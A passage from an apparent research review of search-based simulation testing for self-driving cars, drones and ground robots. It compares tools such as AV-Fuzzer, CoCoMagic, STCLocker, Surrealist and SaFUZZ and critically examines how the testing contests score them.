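| EagleSemble | 0.78 | 46 s | 14% |
| RTE4SDC | 0.77 | 48 s | 100% |
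| KSERESNET | 0.62 | 78 s | 100% |
| Random order | 0.50 | 146 s | 100% |

The scores for ITEP4SDC and EagleSemble cover only the few suites that they ordered successfully, so RoadFury is the strongest of the reliable tools. The highest possible APFD depends on how many tests fail. If 40% of the tests in a suite fail, a perfect order scores 0.80.

These contests no longer run simulations. The organizers look up results in a collection of 32,580 earlier tests, all from three road generators. They now draw each suite at random from the whole collection to make the evaluation less predictable (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*, 2026). The original tests used several driver settings, so a suite can mix tests of a cautious driver with tests of a reckless one. An engineer who reruns tests after an update has results from one driver, so a tool's contest score may not show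 how well it would work for that engineer.

### Driver-assistance systems

In 2018 Raja Ben Abdessalem and colleagues published two studies of industrial driver-assistance software, both using the commercial driving simulator PreScan. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) includes both studies among the 32 papers it reviews.

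The first study tested an automated emergency braking system by varying the road, a pedestrian and the weather. Its search combined NSGA-II with decision trees, an approach Nejati and colleagues later repeated on a parking system. It found 78% more distinct critical tests than NSGA-II alone. The trees also gave engineers a readable description of each region of the search space. A branch might show that most failures involve a pedestrian crossing quickly just after a bend.

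The second study looked for features that work separately but interfere with each other. The system combined cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking, which all send commands to the same brakes and accelerator. An integration component determines which command takes priority. If cruise control commands acceleration to follow the car in front while pedestrian protection commands braking, a wrong priority rule can cause a crash even though pedestrian protection worked correctly.

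The team's search algorithm, FITEST, combined three scores: how close a test came to triggering a priority rule that no earlier test had triggered, how close it came to breaking a safety requirement, and how close the component came to overriding a safer command with a more dangerous one. On two versions of the system, FITEST found more than twice as many interaction failures as searches guided by rule coverage alone or distance to failure alone. Engineers confirmed that the failures were real faults that they had missed when analysing the features and their requirements.

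This result depended on access to the priority rules. An end-to-end network has no such rules for a search to cover, which may partly explain why FITEST did no better than random search on TransFuser in the experiments described earlier.

### Changing the traffic

AV-Fuzzer, LawBreaker, AutoFuzz and DoppelTest, published between 2020 and 2023, control the traffic around the car. All but AutoFuzz focus on Baidu's Apollo. According to Tang and colleagues, Apollo had reached version 7.0 by December 2021. The results don't show whether versions released after those tested have the same faults.

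| Tool | What the search changes | Software tested | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer (2020) | Manoeuvres of surrounding vehicles | Apollo 3.5 | Five types of safety violation |
| LawBreaker (2022) | Traffic scenes, to break the law in different ways | Apollo, version 7.0 or earlier | 14 violations of Chinese traffic law; 173 tests ended in accidents |
| AutoFuzz (2023) | Road position, other road users and weather | One learned, two rule-based and one industrial-grade controller | Hundreds of traffic violations |
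| DoppelTest (2023) | Routes and timing of several cars, pedestrians and traffic signals | Apollo 7.0 | 123 violations, from eight kinds of bug |

The numbers in the last column can't be used to rank the tools because they measure different things. AV-Fuzzer groups similar crashes into types, while AutoFuzz counts two violations separately if their test settings differ enough. Hundreds of AutoFuzz violations could therefore come from a few faults.

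AV-Fuzzer's fitness is roughly the free space around the car minus the distance it needs to stop. If the car has 30 m of free road and needs 25 m, the margin is 5 m, and the search changes the other vehicles' manoeuvres to reduce it. When progress stalls, the search restarts from a very different scene, which helps it find different types of crash. The methods it was compared with found at most two types.

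AutoFuzz uses a neural network to pick the candidate tests most likely to cause new violations. It found 10% to 39% more distinct violations than the best competing method, depending on the scenario. The team then used the violations to further train Learning by Cheating, a neural network controller from 2019, and found fewer violations in the new version.

Surrounding vehicles that follow a script can drive into the car under test, and such a crash may not be the car's fault. DoppelTest avoids this by having a copy of Apollo drive every car, so when two cars collide, at least one copy has made a mistake. However, the tests may never reveal a shared habit that works between copies of Apollo but works badly with human drivers, such as always waiting too long at a junction.

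LawBreaker tests cars against formal versions of traffic laws instead of the usual requirement to arrive without a crash. Drivers can often break a law in several ways. At a red light, a driver might cross the line when going straight ahead, or turn right where this is permitted but block someone who has priority. LawBreaker searches for each kind of violation separately. Because it checks traffic laws, it can report a car that runs a red light at an empty junction, which a search for small distances between the car and other objects would miss.

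### End-to-end systems

Testers of an end-to-end system can't tell from intermediate results whether the car failed to detect an obstacle or detected it and planned badly, so they have to judge the driving itself. The MORLOT experiments showed that they also need a fair random baseline.

*Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents CoCoMagic, the tool that scores a test by how differently two versions of a system violate a metamorphic relation. CoCoMagic evolves scenes in one population and changes to those scenes in another, and tests them in combination. The team used it in the CARLA simulator to compare the original InterFuser with a version they had retrained on newly collected driving data.

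In one test, the search added rain and a pedestrian on a crossing. The original version stopped at a safe distance, while the retrained one kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian. Tests of only the dry, empty crossing would not have revealed the change.

The team compared CoCoMagic with a standard genetic algorithm and random search. They gave each method 500 simulations per search and repeated every search ten times. Each test took about two minutes. When a test showed a clear violation, they ran it twice more and used the median so that one odd run would not skew the search.

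CoCoMagic's tests had an average difference score of 1.55, compared with 1.11 for random search and 1.01 for the genetic algorithm. With medium requirements for severity and variety, CoCoMagic found nearly twice as many distinct tests as either. The genetic algorithm found more than CoCoMagic only when the team required the tests to be very different from each other and accepted milder differences in behaviour. The genetic algorithm's average score was no better than random search's, so CoCoMagic's gain probably came from splitting the problem between two populations.

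The search can also stay close to conditions the system has driven in before. The team recorded about 800 moments from InterFuser's earlier drives, started the search from them and penalized tests that moved too far from them. This cut the average distance to the nearest recorded scene by 47%, but the search found fewer distinct differences. The recordings came from CARLA, so the tests became more like earlier simulated drives, which may differ from real traffic.

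The team also extracted simple rules from the results. One rule, which covered about 6% of the differences, was that the retrained system did better than the original when vehicles on the left kept a steady speed and fixed obstacles were straight ahead or to the right.

**Adversarial traffic in camera images.** Networks trained on real photographs may drive badly in an ordinary simulator only because its graphics look unrealistic. In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) addressed this with a generative model that turns the positions of lanes and vehicles into realistic camera images. They used it to test UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end systems from 2023, on 500 traffic recordings from Waymo's public dataset.

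Each test has two runs. In the first, the surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded movements while the system drives and the platform saves its path. A prediction model then proposes 32 paths for one other vehicle, and the platform scores each against the saved path:

score = p × c^a × e^(−bJ), with c = γ^(t − 1)

Here p is the path's probability according to the prediction model, t is the time step at which the path would hit the car, and J measures how jerky the path is. The constant γ lies between 0 and 1, and a and b are weights. In the second run, the vehicle follows the highest-scoring path.

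Suppose two paths are equally smooth, γ is 0.9 and a is 1. The first path has a probability of 0.2 and leads to a collision at step 1, so its collision term is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The second has a probability of 0.3 and leads to a collision at step 11, so its term is 0.3 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.10. The platform chooses the first path because its earlier collision outweighs its lower probability.

| System | Segments completed, recorded traffic | Segments completed, adversarial traffic | Driving score, recorded traffic | Driving score, adversarial traffic |
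|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 87% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| VAD | 81% | 41% | 0.62 | 0.34 |

The cars stayed on the drivable area about as often as before, so the extra failures were mainly collisions. Geng and colleagues did not compare their adversary with a randomly chosen path or another method, so the table shows that a vehicle steered towards the car causes crashes, but not how much the scoring formula contributed. The platform also chooses a path only once, from 32 candidates, and doesn't use the result of the second run to find a more dangerous one.

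Some of the crashes may have been unavoidable. The platform picks a path that would hit the car if the car drove as before, and it rewards early collisions. The team doesn't report whether a competent driver could have avoided the crashes. The systems also received new images only twice a second, which left little time to react.

The generated images are another possible cause of the failures. On a separate dataset, UniAD scored 18.5 out of 100 for object detection with generated images and 37.9 with the originals. Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to the adversarial vehicle because the images look realistic. Both columns of the table come from generated images, so image quality alone can't explain the drop between them. However, poor detection does more harm when a vehicle suddenly cuts in, so image quality and the adversarial vehicle may have caused failures together.

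**Deadlocks between self-driving cars.** A search for crashes will miss cars that stop and wait for each other forever. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for such deadlocks among up to about six cars, all controlled by the same software. For example, a car going straight and a car turning left might each stop for the other.

Their oracle draws an arrow from car A to car B if A has stopped and the predicted paths of the two cars conflict. A closed loop of arrows counts as a deadlock. The oracle treats a car as stopped if it stays below a very low speed, such as 0.01 m/s, for five seconds.

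The fitness function gives higher scores to scenes in which many paths cross and the cars reach a crossing point slowly and at nearly the same time. If one car arrives after 8 seconds and another after 12, the algorithm starts the first 2 seconds later and the second 2 seconds earlier. When this no longer raises the score, it adds a car on a route that crosses the others.

Cheng and colleagues tested Roach, a driving agent trained by reinforcement learning, and OpenCDA, a modular system whose cars communicate with each other. They call Roach end-to-end, but it normally receives the output of a separate perception system. In these tests the simulator gave both systems perfect information about their surroundings, so the deadlocks came from the systems' decisions, not from perception errors.

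Each method had two hours per run on each of four maps: a crossroads, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway entrance. The table gives the average totals over five repetitions. The team watched the recordings to confirm the deadlocks.

| System | Method | Deadlocks flagged | Deadlocks confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Random | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Roach | DoppelTest | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Roach | STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 |
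| OpenCDA | Random | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| OpenCDA | DoppelTest | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| OpenCDA | STCLocker | 122.8 | 48.2 |

On Roach, STCLocker found more than eight times as many confirmed deadlocks as the best baseline. On OpenCDA, it found about 1.7 times as many, but the team confirmed only 39% of the deadlocks flagged in its tests, compared with 56% for DoppelTest and 57% for random search. STCLocker's search seems to have found many scenes that the oracle wrongly flagged as deadlocks, which is a common risk when the score and the oracle both treat crossing paths as a sign of deadlock.

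Cheng and colleagues suggest that Roach cooperates better than OpenCDA because STCLocker flagged about half as many deadlocks in it. The confirmed counts weaken this conclusion, since the two systems had almost the same number of deadlocks after manual review. Neither baseline was designed to find deadlocks. DoppelTest looks for safety violations, so its results are weak evidence of how another method designed to find deadlocks would perform.

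### What developers disclose

These three studies tested publicly available software, even though CoCoMagic's team included a researcher from Huawei and the camera-image study had a co-author from the company ZERON. Song and colleagues note that publications rarely report how companies test their driving systems in practice.

Waymo, which operates robotaxis in the United States, described a process it calls fuzzing in its 2017 safety report. Engineers take a difficult situation, such as a left turn across traffic, and vary the speed of oncoming vehicles and the timing of the traffic lights to create thousands of versions. Waymo doesn't say in the report whether the result of one version determines which version to try next, so fuzzing could be either sampling or guided search.

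In 2022 Waymo researchers published the company's method for testing collision avoidance. They take scenarios from data on human driving, from the system's own testing and from expert knowledge, then compare the software's response with a model of an attentive human driver. They don't list adversarial search as a source. Zhong and colleagues cite Waymo's figure of more than 15 billion simulated miles, but it's impossible to tell from the total how many of those miles were difficult or how the company chose them.

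Researchers at Uber's former self-driving unit described an adversarial method called AdvSim in 2021. It alters the paths of recorded vehicles to endanger the self-driving car and changes the lidar data to match, so it tests perception as well as planning. The researchers found thousands of dangerous scenarios across several driving systems, and training the systems on them made the systems safer. They did not report whether Uber used AdvSim to decide if its software was ready for the road.

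## Testing drones

Most research on search-based drone testing uses the PX4 autopilot with its obstacle-avoidance module. Many teams have tested it on the same missions, so their results are easier to compare than those for cars. But nearly all of these tests check for one kind of failure, flying too close to a stationary box.

### PX4 and Aerialist

The PX4 autopilot can fly aircraft ranging from four-rotor drones to ones that take off vertically and cruise on wings. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) calls it the leading research platform for drones. PX4 keeps the drone stable and flies it between waypoints, while a separate module, PX4-Avoidance, steers it around obstacles that the drone's camera detects.

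Shrinah and Bennett (2025) explain in *Model-Based UAV Test Case Generation* that the module's planner uses an algorithm called 3DVFH*, which divides the directions around the drone into a grid and marks the ones that obstacles block. It penalizes free directions more the further they point away from the goal, and looks a few steps ahead before choosing one.

Aerialist, the test bench described earlier, stores each test as a text file that lists the drone's settings, its mission, the simulator, the obstacles and any commands to send during the flight. A search tool therefore only has to change the obstacle entries, run the file and read the clearance from the flight log. Aerialist originally worked only with PX4. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* explains that its developers later separated the general parts from the PX4 commands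 so that they could also test a legged robot.

### Starting from a recorded flight

Surrealist, the tool that moved the second box in the opening example, can start from the log of a real flight. It first rebuilds that flight in the simulator by adjusting the obstacles until the simulated drone follows nearly the same path as the real one. It then alters the obstacles to look for failures. Any failure it finds is therefore only a small change away from a real flight, which makes it harder to dismiss as far-fetched.

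All ten searches in the 2023 study reduced the clearance to zero, but they started from the same seed test, so they don't show how often the method would succeed from other seed tests.

### The scoring formula in the drone contests

The drone-testing contests began in 2024 and have used Surrealist as the baseline each year. The organizers give each tool a mission with no obstacles, and the tool must place boxes so that the drone flies dangerously close to them. The boxes must stand on the ground inside a marked area, must not overlap, and must leave the drone a way through.

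The organizers fly each test several times. A flight earns 5 points if the drone comes within 0.25 m of a box, 2 points if it comes within 1 m, 1 point if it comes within 1.5 m, and otherwise nothing. The score for the test is:

score = 10 × average points / (number of boxes² × flight time in minutes)

Suppose the drone passes a box at 0.2, 0.8 and 1.3 m in three flights of two minutes each. The flights earn 5, 2 and 1 points, an average of 2.67. With two boxes, the score is 26.7 / (4 × 2) = 3.33. With three, it is 26.7 / (9 × 2) = 1.48.

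A third box is therefore worth adding only if it more than doubles the points. A test with one box would score four times as much as a test with two for the same clearances, but the planner can usually handle a single box. Most tools now use two, which also makes a test easier to rebuild with real obstacles.

Averaging points instead of distances favours tests that occasionally go very wrong. A test with one crash and two safe flights averages 1.67 points, while a test in which the drone always passes at 1.2 m averages only 1. Dividing by flight time lowers the score when the drone gets stuck, although that is arguably a worse failure than scraping an obstacle and flying on. A test with two boxes scores 6.25 if the drone scrapes one and finishes in two minutes, but only 1.5 if it gets stuck against the box until the 500-second limit.

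### 2024: many tests

Khatiri and colleagues used six missions with three to six waypoints in the first contest. Each tool could simulate 200 tests per mission, with up to four boxes in each test. It then submitted the failing tests it had found.

Some tools submitted more than 100 tests for a single mission, too many to check. The organizers drew 20 at random, flew each five times and added up the scores. Each remaining test earned half the average score of those 20. The organizers then penalized similar tests. If five of the 20 produced nearly identical flight paths, the suite lost a quarter of its score.

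| Tool | Method | Boxes per test | Tests submitted | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOGAN-UAV | Generative model | 3 | 414 | 53.69 |
| TUMB | Monte Carlo tree search | 1–4 | 707 | 52.00 |
| CAMBA | Mutation guided by flight logs | 2 | 234 | 41.11 |
| DeepHyperion-UAV | Illumination search | 2 | 83 | 21.31 |
| AmbieGen | Evolutionary search with a route planner | 1–4 | 358 | 18.47 |
| Surrealist | Local search (baseline) | 2 | 43 | 9.67 |
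| TAIiST | Language model | 2–4 | 88 | 5.81 |

The scoring rules favored large test suites. A suite of 150 tests scored 4.25 times as much as a suite of 20 tests of the same quality. The penalty for near copies covered only the 20 tests that the organizers flew, so near copies among the other 130 were not penalized. The two tools with the most tests, TUMB and WOGAN-UAV, took the top two places. The rules disadvantaged Surrealist most, because it uses many simulations to improve one layout.

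Scores also depended on the mission. CS4 had the lowest total score across all tools. CAMBA, which came third overall, scored zero on it, and DeepHyperion-UAV scored highest with only ten tests. Shrinah and colleagues later calculated that 57% of CS4's planned route lies outside the area where boxes can be placed, compared with 45% for CS2, where scores were almost twice as high.

### 2025: few tests, spread out

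After the first contest, Khatiri and colleagues planned to limit the size of test suites so that they could evaluate every test. In 2025 each tool could run up to 100 simulations per mission and choose up to 20 tests for scoring, so extra tests no longer earned points. The limit on boxes also fell to three.

The organizers also replaced the similarity penalty with a separate diversity score, which compares the ground that the boxes cover in different tests. If the boxes in two tests cover 100 m² each and share 20 m², their similarity is 20 / 180 = 0.11. The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity. On each of three missions, the organizers ranked the tools by failure score and by diversity, and gave the failure rank three times the weight of the diversity rank. The table shows the results that Shrinah and Bennett presented, with the scores summed over the three missions.

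| Tool | Critical tests among those scored | Failure score | Diversity score | Weighted rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Random | 24 of 57 | 17.26 | 2.57 | 6.50 |
| Evolv-1 | 20 of 60 | 13.04 | 2.57 | 7.75 |
| TGen-UQ | 2 of 17 | 1.95 | 2.84 | 10.75 |
| PALM | 40 of 60 | 4.52 | 1.47 | 12.00 |
| Surrealist | 15 of 38 | 6.21 | 0.60 | 12.00 |
| OptObstacles | 1 of 12 | 0.44 | 2.75 | 13.25 |

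TGen-UQ came third with two critical tests, ahead of PALM with 40. *TGen-UQ at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (2025) describes how the tool uses Q-learning to place the boxes. PALM was two places ahead on failures in total across the three missions, but TGen-UQ was 11 places ahead on diversity. That lead put TGen-UQ ahead overall, even though failure ranks had three times the weight of diversity ranks. Ranks don't show the size of a lead, and a few scattered boxes score well on diversity whether or not the drone has trouble with them.

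The runner-up, Lechthaler, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolv-1 at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*, used an evolutionary algorithm. The winner, Shrinah and Eder's tool, did not use guided search at all. It works as follows:

1. Place a box 2 m wide and 20 m high across the drone's route, with a random position, length and angle.
2. Place a second box at right angles to it and 1.75 times as long, so that the drone can't easily fly around the far end. The gap must be small enough to force an S-shaped path but wide enough for the planner to find a way through.
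3. Estimate the flight path in a simple simulator and discard the test if the estimated clearance is 1.5 m or more.
4. Fly the remaining tests in the full simulator and keep those that turn out to be critical.

The simple simulator can predict the drone's path because it runs the same planner as the full one. Shrinah and Eder report that it is about ten times faster, while Shrinah and Bennett later report 1.5 hours for 1,000 tests instead of about 100 hours. The tool never uses one result to choose the next test. Its advantage came from knowledge of how the planner fails, which helped more than the feedback the other tools collected with only 100 simulations per mission.

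### 2026: varied flights

Shrinah and colleagues showed with their surrogate method that different boxes don't necessarily make a drone fly differently. In 2026 the organizers split diversity into two scores, input diversity for the boxes and output diversity for the flight paths. The failure rank now counted for half of the result and each diversity rank for a quarter.

The organizers calculate output diversity by measuring the distance between each test's flight path and the most similar other path in the suite, then averaging these distances. A near copy of another path therefore contributes almost nothing, however different the rest of the suite is.

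Shrinah and colleagues recalculated the 2026 scores from the published simulation data. The table leaves out their own tool and ranks only the other three. ICST promised separate rankings for its two venues in its call for entries, so the official order may differ.

| Tool | Critical tests among those scored | Failure score | Average output diversity | Weighted rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
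| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 47.68 | 3.4 | 4.25 |
| TLQD | 21 of 60 | 16.90 | 25.8 | 6.00 |
| Surrealist | 21 of 53 | 20.69 | 2.6 | 7.75 |

TLQD's flights were far more varied than those of the other tools, but about two-thirds of its scored tests were harmless. Both diversity scores include harmless tests, so a tool can raise its scores by sending the drone on unusual but safe detours. Measuring diversity only among critical tests would prevent this.

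In 2026, Surrealist found as many critical tests as TLQD and had a higher failure score, but it came last because its tests were similar to each other. Its results also varied widely between missions, with 17 critical tests on CS2 and none on CS5.

### Commands at the wrong moment

Some drone failures aren't caused by obstacles. In 2020 a drone in Britain received unreliable GPS and compass signals and automatically switched to a mode in which it no longer held its position. The operator didn't notice the change at first and lost control, and the drone crashed.

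In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) used a tool called SaFUZZ to look for failures of this kind in Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system their group has developed over eight years. Its software tracks the stage of the mission, such as taking off or hovering, while PX4 separately tracks the flight mode, which determines who controls the drone. A human pilot can also change the mode by remote control. Each part may work correctly on its own but respond badly when a command arrives at an awkward moment.

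A SaFUZZ test specifies a mission stage, a flight mode, a command and a delay. For example, the pilot might try to take control 600 milliseconds after take-off begins. The tool runs the mission in a simulator, waits for the chosen stage and mode, and sends the command after the delay. It can also add wind, GPS noise or compass interference.

A drone can finish its mission and still fail these tests. If the pilot takes over and the drone carries on with its route, it has ignored a command. The team therefore wrote a decision tree that checks what should have happened after each command. The tree also sets aside invalid tests, such as those in which the drone never reached the required stage. Writing the tree took about six hours, plus an hour or two of corrections.

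The team ran 11,160 tests in 248 hours, and 77 of them failed. SaFUZZ grouped similar failures and ran more tests around examples from each group to find the conditions that caused them. In one case, the pilot tried to take over during take-off, with 20 runs for each range of delays:

| Delay before the pilot's command | Runs in which the drone ignored it |
|---|---|
| 0.05–1 second | 100% |
| 1–5 seconds | 65% |
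| 5–10 seconds | 0% |

The drone starts its take-off in one flight mode and then switches to another. It did not respond to the pilot until the switch was complete, which the developers hadn't known.

The 77 failed runs fell into 11 cases. Drone Response's lead architect confirmed seven as faults in how the system handled modes and mission stages, and one as a fault in PX4. The other three were false alarms caused by gaps in the decision tree. The developers had found only one of the eight faults during 18 months of ordinary development, which included thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

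The team then tried to reproduce six of the faults on a real six-rotor drone and succeeded with four. In one of these, the drone switched rapidly between landing and flying its mission, and a pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The other two faults involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross, which suggests that the simulator modelled geofences poorly.

SaFUZZ chooses its tests at random within limits set by experts, and uses the results only to investigate failures it has already found. A guided search would need to score how close a drone came to ignoring a command, which is harder to define than how close it came to hitting a box. Chambers and colleagues did not compare SaFUZZ with another automated method, so their study doesn't show whether simpler random testing would have found the same faults.

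### Landing, wind and swarms

Many delivery and inspection drones land on a printed marker. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system, in which one program finds the marker in the camera image, another plans a path around obstacles, and a third turns the path into commands for the autopilot. An error in any of these programs can make the drone miss the marker or hit something on the way down. Jiang and colleagues add that many commercial developers still rely heavily on real flights and skip simulation.

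GARL, a tool that Linfeng Liang and colleagues presented in 2025, searches for failures during these landings. A genetic algorithm sets up the scene before the flight, and a reinforcement-learning agent then moves people, animals and other objects while the drone descends. Splitting the work leaves the agent with less to learn. GARL's violation rate was up to 18% higher than that of earlier methods, and the failures it found were up to 58% more varied. The team reproduced most of the types of violation with real drones.

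Wind has received less attention in the contests. In 2024 the organizers hoped to add wind, lighting, trees and buildings in later editions, but the 2026 task was still to place boxes. Their *UAV Testing Competition Dataset* records wind speed, direction and gusts for each simulated flight, so researchers can use it to study how wind affects clearance. Of the 11 cases that SaFUZZ reported, none was attributed to wind, although GPS noise caused one.

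PGFuzz, which Hyungsub Kim and colleagues presented in 2021, varies pilot commands, the autopilot's settings and environmental conditions such as wind. It checks whether the drone breaks written rules, for example that it must not release its parachute while climbing. PGFuzz scores how close the drone is to breaking a rule and favours inputs that bring it closer. The tool found 156 previously unknown bugs in PX4 and two other control programs, and developers acknowledged 106 of them. The total of 156 covers all three kinds of input, so it doesn't show how many of the bugs depend on wind.

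In a swarm, one drone's error can make another crash. In 2023, Yingao Yao, Pritam Dash and Karthik Pattabiraman searched for such failures with SwarmFuzz, a tool that feeds false GPS positions to one drone. The swarm's control algorithm makes neighbouring drones react, which can push one of them into an obstacle. SwarmFuzz chooses which drone to mislead and which to endanger based on which drones influence each other most. It then adjusts the timing of the false signals to bring the endangered drone closer to the obstacle. On a widely used swarm algorithm, it succeeded in 48.8% of cases on average, about ten times the rate of random testing. Larger swarms were more vulnerable to the same GPS error.

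## Testing ground robots

A ground robot can stop when its navigation software has low confidence in the route. Testers therefore have to distinguish collisions from cases where the robot stopped too early or never found a way through, because these failures usually come from different parts of the software.

### How a mobile robot navigates

*Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the two planners that mobile robots typically use. The global planner chooses a route across the map, and the local planner changes the path when the sensors detect an obstacle. Both depend on localisation, which estimates the robot's position on the map. Many robots also have a separate safety stop that halts them just before a likely collision.

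| Part | Job | Tests that stress it |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Estimates the robot's position | Noisy or missing laser readings, long missions |
| Global planner | Chooses a route across the map | Mazes, rooms with long detours |
| Local planner | Steers around detected obstacles | Narrow gaps, offset boxes, doorways |
| Safety stop | Halts the robot before a collision | Tight corners, obstacles that appear close ahead |
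| Locomotion | Turns the path into movements of wheels or legs | Stairs, slopes, loose ground |

The component that ends a run may not be the one at fault. If the local planner takes a corner too tightly and the safety stop halts the robot, the log records a stop, even though the safety stop worked correctly and the planner was at fault.

### Surrealist on a four-legged robot

ANYbotics makes ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* describes how researchers and company engineers adapted Surrealist, the drone-testing tool, to test ANYmal's obstacle avoidance. The work took three months, with one researcher spending about 80% of their time on it, but needed only about 600 lines of new code across two testing tools.

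The fitness function is still the smallest distance to an obstacle, but it now treats the robot as a box instead of a point. The search can also change the robot's starting position. This is useful when testing with a standard doorway, which has a fixed size but looks different to the robot from different angles.

The team made five seed layouts by hand, each with a 10 m mission past stationary obstacles. Three were symmetrical, with two boxes, two cylinders or two parallel walls 2 m apart. The fourth had two offset boxes, and the fifth was an L-shaped corridor. Surrealist generated 429 tests from these seeds against an experimental navigation algorithm, A. The team then ran the same tests on a newer algorithm, B, and generated 422 more against B.

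Each run counted as a success if the robot reached its goal in time without a collision, a safety stop if the safety layer halted it close to an obstacle, or a timeout if it ran out of time. The table shows the success rates, with safety stops in brackets.

| Layout | A, on tests generated against A | B, on tests generated against A | B, on tests generated against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | 39.2% (40.5%) | 81.1% (5.4%) | 72.5% (12.2%) |
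| Offset boxes | 42.1% (44.9%) | 69.2% (0.0%) | 89.8% (8.3%) |
| Corridor | 37.5% (39.8%) | 75.0% (12.5%) | 64.7% (11.8%) |
| Cylinders | 75.0% (23.2%) | 98.3% (1.8%) | 76.3% (22.0%) |
| L-shaped corridor | 23.1% (52.9%) | 48.1% (16.4%) | 34.8% (5.6%) |
| All tests | 40.3% (42.2%) | 71.2% (7.7%) | 68.3% (11.1%) |

Algorithm A had trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 m. Sometimes it went in too close to an obstacle and triggered the safety stop. At other times it did not enter a gap that was wide enough and ran out of time looking for another route. In one L-shaped corridor, A came within 3 cm of the corner and stopped, while B took a wider turn and stayed 10 cm away.

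B's advantage came entirely from fewer safety stops, which fell from about 181 to 33 on the first suite. By subtraction, timeouts on that suite rose from about 75 to 91. On the offset boxes, they rose from 13% of runs to 31%. The success rate alone does not show this increase in timeouts.

### How much the comparison supports

The first suite favours B because Surrealist selected obstacle positions that brought A close to a collision, without searching for positions that were difficult for B. If two algorithms were equally good but failed in different places, a suite generated against one would make the other look better. A fairer comparison uses the suite generated against each algorithm, where A succeeded in 40.3% of tests and B in 68.3%. B still leads clearly, by 28 points. Running A on B's suite would have completed the comparison, but the team did not report doing so.

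The team also concluded that Surrealist had adapted to B's particular weaknesses, because B's success rate fell from 71.2% to 68.3% on its own suite. The drop is 2.9 percentage points. If all the tests were independent, the standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance, would be:

√(0.712 × 0.288 / 429 + 0.683 × 0.317 / 422) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points

The drop is therefore smaller than one standard error. The real uncertainty is larger still, because tests from the same seed are variations on one layout and so aren't independent. Treating the five layouts as the sample gives an average drop of 6.7 points with a standard error of about 7. B did worse on four of the five layouts, by 9 to 22 points, which suggests the search adapted to it. But B did 21 points better on the offset boxes, and five layouts are too few to be sure.

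The study reports no random baseline, so it gives no evidence that search worked better than random testing, though its introduction says random testing often misses such failures. A's low success rate shows that the generated tests were hard for A, but random boxes of the same sizes in the same area might have been just as hard, especially since A struggled with any gap below 1.5 m.

### Six months at the company

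After the pilot, ANYbotics used the tool for six months on its own navigation software. A senior engineer who had not taken part in the pilot led the work. The engineers used three of the five seeds to generate a test suite against the current release, then ran it on four candidates for the next release. Field tests of the current release revealed two new types of failure, and the lead researcher generated suites to reproduce and study them in simulation.

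The company keeps the suites, the failures and the success rates from this period confidential. The public evidence is a survey of eight engineers, who first watched a 14-minute video about the project. Three had used the tool, and the other five knew it from presentations and discussions. Two ANYbotics employees co-wrote the study.

All eight rated the tool effective or very effective at finding unknown failures. Three said it was significantly faster than their existing methods, while four found the speed comparable and saw automation as the main benefit. One engineer would not release a navigation algorithm without first testing it with Surrealist, while another still wanted a further round of real-world tests.

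One engineer said Surrealist had already produced every failure they had seen. That is hard to reconcile with the two new types of failure from the field, unless the engineer didn't know of them or was thinking of the suites made afterwards. The survey is good evidence that engineers found the tool useful enough to keep, but it can't show how many faults the tool found or missed.

### Rooms and mazes

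ANYmal's missions were short and nearly straight, so they mainly tested the local planner. Mazes and cluttered rooms make the route itself harder. Humeniuk and colleagues ran their AmbieGen experiments on a simulated Pioneer 3-AT, a wheeled robot whose laser scanner has a range of 10 m.

AmbieGen's evolutionary search starts from random rooms, most of which are easy. In *Reinforcement learning informed evolutionary search for autonomous systems testing*, Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) tried to give the search a better start. Their tool, RIGAA, which came second in the 2023 road-generating contest, first trains an agent to build difficult mazes in a 40 × 40 m room. As in AmbieGen, each strip of the room holds one wall, and a maze counts as harder if the route to the goal is longer, so the agent earns a higher reward for a longer route. It loses 100 points for an invalid maze, such as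 one with no way through.

After 500,000 training steps, the agent built mazes with an average route of 87 m, compared with 57 m for randomly generated mazes. RIGAA uses the agent to create about 40% of the first generation, creates the rest at random, and then runs NSGA-II as usual. Varying the agent's share between 20% and 100% made little difference.

The team then gave each method two hours in a full simulator. The robot was Ant, a four-legged model trained to walk by reinforcement learning. The score was 1 divided by the share of waypoints the robot reached, so a score of 5 means it reached 20% of them.

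| Method | Average score of the final tests | Average score of the best test |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 3.2 | 12.3 |
| NSGA-II from a random start | 7.0 | 13.2 |
| RIGAA | 8.2 | 16.1 |

RIGAA's average score was about 18% higher than NSGA-II's, but the effect was small. A random RIGAA test would be harder than a random NSGA-II test about 58% of the time. The inverted score also exaggerates differences between bad runs. The best scores of 13.2 and 16.1 correspond to a robot reaching roughly 8% and 6% of its waypoints, so both runs failed near the start. The two hours exclude the time spent training the agent.

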